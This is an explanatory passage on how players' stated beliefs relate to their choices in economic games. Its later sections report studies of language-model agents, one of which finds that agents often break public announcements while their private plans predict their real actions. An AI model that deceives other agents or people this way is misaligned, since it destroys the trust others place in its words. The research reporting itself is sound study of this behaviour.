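Rey-Biel's experiment also differed from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's in other ways, so a comparison within one experiment is more informative. In Rey-Biel (2009), *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, 78% of actions in the constant-sum games matched the equilibrium, compared with 70.2% across all ten games. Equilibrium play was therefore less common in the other games. This is only indirect evidence about the gap, because an equilibrium action is not always the best response to the player's stated beliefs.

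Some mismatches have nothing to do with beliefs. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response in Sequential Constant Sum Games*, players took turns in Rey-Biel's games, so second movers knew the first mover's choice and had nothing to predict. They still failed to choose the best response 15% of the time. When players chose simultaneously, 27% of choices were not best responses to stated beliefs, so difficulty in comparing payoffs could account for more than half of those failures.

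### Beliefs in trust games

In a trust game, the first player receives some money, say $10, and decides how much to send to the second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Both can gain if the first player sends money, but their interests are opposed once it arrives, because every dollar one gets is a dollar less for the other.

Concern for the other player makes these choices hard to interpret too. Someone who sends $5 and expects $3 back may have failed to act on their belief, or may have wanted to be generous.

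Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, addressed this problem by changing what first players had reason to believe. They randomly varied the amount that came back and told only the first player about the change. A generous person may send more than a selfish one with the same belief, but both have more reason to send money if they learn that more will come back. Beliefs had a significant effect on how much people sent. This is better evidence than a correlation, which could arise if people invented beliefs to justify their choices. The experiment shows that beliefs influence choices when interests are partly shared, but it does not show whether this influence is stronger or weaker than when interests are opposed.

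*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies language models playing human characters in the trust game. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age, education or political views affect the amount people send. The models then played 50 characters with different traits, and the researchers measured the correlation between the predicted ranking of each trait's levels by amount sent and the ranking in the simulated choices. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

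The typical correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Explaining the trust game before asking about trust did not improve the correlation. When the models predicted dollar amounts directly, they greatly exaggerated the influence of personality. For openness to experience, their predictions overstated by about 55 percentage points how much of the variation the trait explained. The correlations are rough because many traits have few levels. "US citizen" has only two, for example, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

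The researchers then gave the models a belief to use when playing the characters:

| Belief in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own stated belief | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A slightly altered version | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| A heavily altered version | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show the correlation between the altered belief and the simulated choices. Feeding the models' own stated beliefs back to them made the two Llama models more consistent and Gemma less consistent. None of the models reliably followed an altered belief. Llama 3.1 70B's results are roughly what we would expect if it had ignored the alterations, since the slightly altered belief was still close to the one it had stated.

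The models also forecast how much a single character would send in each round to a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. In most cases, their errors grew the further ahead they forecast, up to six rounds.

These beliefs are about the character the model is playing, not the other player. An error therefore means that the model failed to predict its own behaviour, rather than that it failed to choose a best response. One advantage is that a generous character does not count as inconsistent if the model predicted the generosity. But the experiment has no version with different interests, and all three models date from 2024.

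### Asking for beliefs in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, each player has a private reason not to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Suppose five players have 5 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies all contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally. Each token contributed returns 0.3 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.7 tokens while the group gains 0.5 overall.

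As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player should contribute nothing in a single round, whatever they believe about the others. People who contribute more when they expect others to contribute more may want to match what others give or avoid being taken advantage of. A test that assumes players are selfish would classify all of these people as inconsistent.

Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, compared groups who earned money for accurate beliefs, groups who reported beliefs without payment and groups who reported none. The paid groups reported significantly more accurate beliefs, which supports economists' practice of paying for accuracy. Their contributions also rose slightly more steeply with their stated beliefs than those of the unpaid groups. This may be only because paid players reported more carefully, since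 careless reports would hide some of the connection between beliefs and contributions.

Players who were paid for their beliefs also tended to contribute more than those in the other two groups. More careful reporting can't explain the higher contributions, so the paid questions seem to have changed what people did. Contributions should have fallen if the questions had simply made players think like selfish strategists. Perhaps thinking harder about what others would give made people more willing to match it.

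Paid belief questions also changed play in Rutström and Wilcox's game of opposed interests, so this side effect occurs in more than one kind of game. An experimenter who found a smaller gap in one kind of game would need to check whether the questions had caused the difference.

### What players tell one another

In the experiments above, people reported their beliefs to an experimenter. The other player did not see the report, so people had no strategic reason to lie. But a report to another player can change what that player does.

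When players share interests, telling the truth helps them both. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice and Bob could earn 10 instead of 5 if she could first tell him what her light means. In the betting game, by contrast, a caller who plans to call every bet should hide this from the bettor, who would otherwise stop bluffing. The caller would rather say they plan to fold, which would encourage more bluffs. A sensible bettor knows this and ignores what the caller says.

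Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the classic analysis of cases where interests partly align. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A listener wants to choose that number, while the adviser wants the choice to be 0.1 higher. If the listener trusted exact reports, the adviser would exaggerate, so exact reports can't be credible.

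The adviser can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.65 or 0.15. An adviser who knows that the number is 0.3 wants a choice of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 0.15 if the number is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, and so has no reason to lie. If the adviser wanted a choice more than 0.25 above the true number, the adviser could not credibly tell the listener anything. As the two players' interests get closer, the adviser's messages can become more precise.

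### Promises between language models

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what language models wrote privately with what they told one another. The models reported what they themselves would do rather than what they expected others to do, but the incentives to mislead are similar. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds and were told to maximise their own outcome. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action. The announcements were not binding and carried no penalty.

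This table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model:

| Game | When breaking a promise to cooperate pays | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | Never, if the others make full effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Public Goods | Always | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (a lake collapses if the group catches too many fish) | If the lake can bear a larger catch | 74% | 54% | 10% |
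| Volunteer's Dilemma (everyone loses if nobody volunteers) | If someone else volunteers | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| El Farol Bar (going is fun only if fewer than half go) | If at most one other agent goes | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Diner's Dilemma (diners split the bill equally) | Always | 97% | 27% | 98% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude broke the fewest announcements in Weakest Link, the game in which players' interests are most closely aligned. But interests do not explain the whole pattern. A selfish player always gains by breaking a promise to cooperate in both Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, yet GPT-5.2 broke 26% of its announcements in one game and 97% in the other.

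Breaking an announcement is also not always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had kept their word. In El Farol, they nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. Two of the five could have earned 10 each by going, but over 1,000 decisions only one agent ever went.

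Honesty does not imply cooperation either. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because it stopped promising to order the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one. In Public Goods, Claude's announcements became more honest while the group's earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 per round. GPT-5.2 also became honest in that game, but its groups ended up contributing almost nothing.

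The private plans usually predicted actions better than the announcements did. Shi and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison in the three games with two actions. In this table, the number before the slash is how often the final action matched the private plan, and the number after it is how often it matched the announcement:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
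| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% / 3.3% | 99.5% / 73.3% | 99.4% / 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5% / 50.7% | 68.4% / 63.4% | 100% / 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7% / 70.8% | 64.4% / 38.1% | 90.5% / 34.3% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's private plans predicted its actions nearly perfectly, but its announcements had almost no relation to what it did. The exception is the Volunteer's Dilemma, where GPT-5.2's plans predicted its actions less well. Agents wrote their plans before hearing the others' announcements, so some may have changed their minds for good reason when they learned who else was volunteering.

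The private plans probably look more reliable than they would in an ordinary conversation, because the researchers repeated each agent's plan in the prompt for its final choice. In Mannekote and colleagues' experiment, a similar reminder made two of the three models more consistent. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plans may not reflect the computations behind the choice.

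Shi and colleagues also placed a single agent running one model among four agents running another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first earned an average of 0.82 per round among GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37. It earned 0.02 among Claude agents, which earned 2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding and the other models do not.

This can be checked against the payoffs, which imply that the other four agents almost always ordered the expensive dish. In that case, Llama gets 2 if it does the same and −1.80 if it orders the cheap one, so it must have ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time among GPT-5.2 agents and 52% of the time among Claude agents. The GPT-5.2 agents' announcements were false 79% of the time, so they may well have misled Llama. But the Claude agents' announcements were false only 14% of the time, and Llama ordered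 the cheap dish more often with them, so misplaced trust in announcements does not explain its choices well. Llama ordered the cheap dish almost every time with its own copies, so it may have been trying to cooperate with the Claude agents even though they had mostly told it that they would not cooperate.
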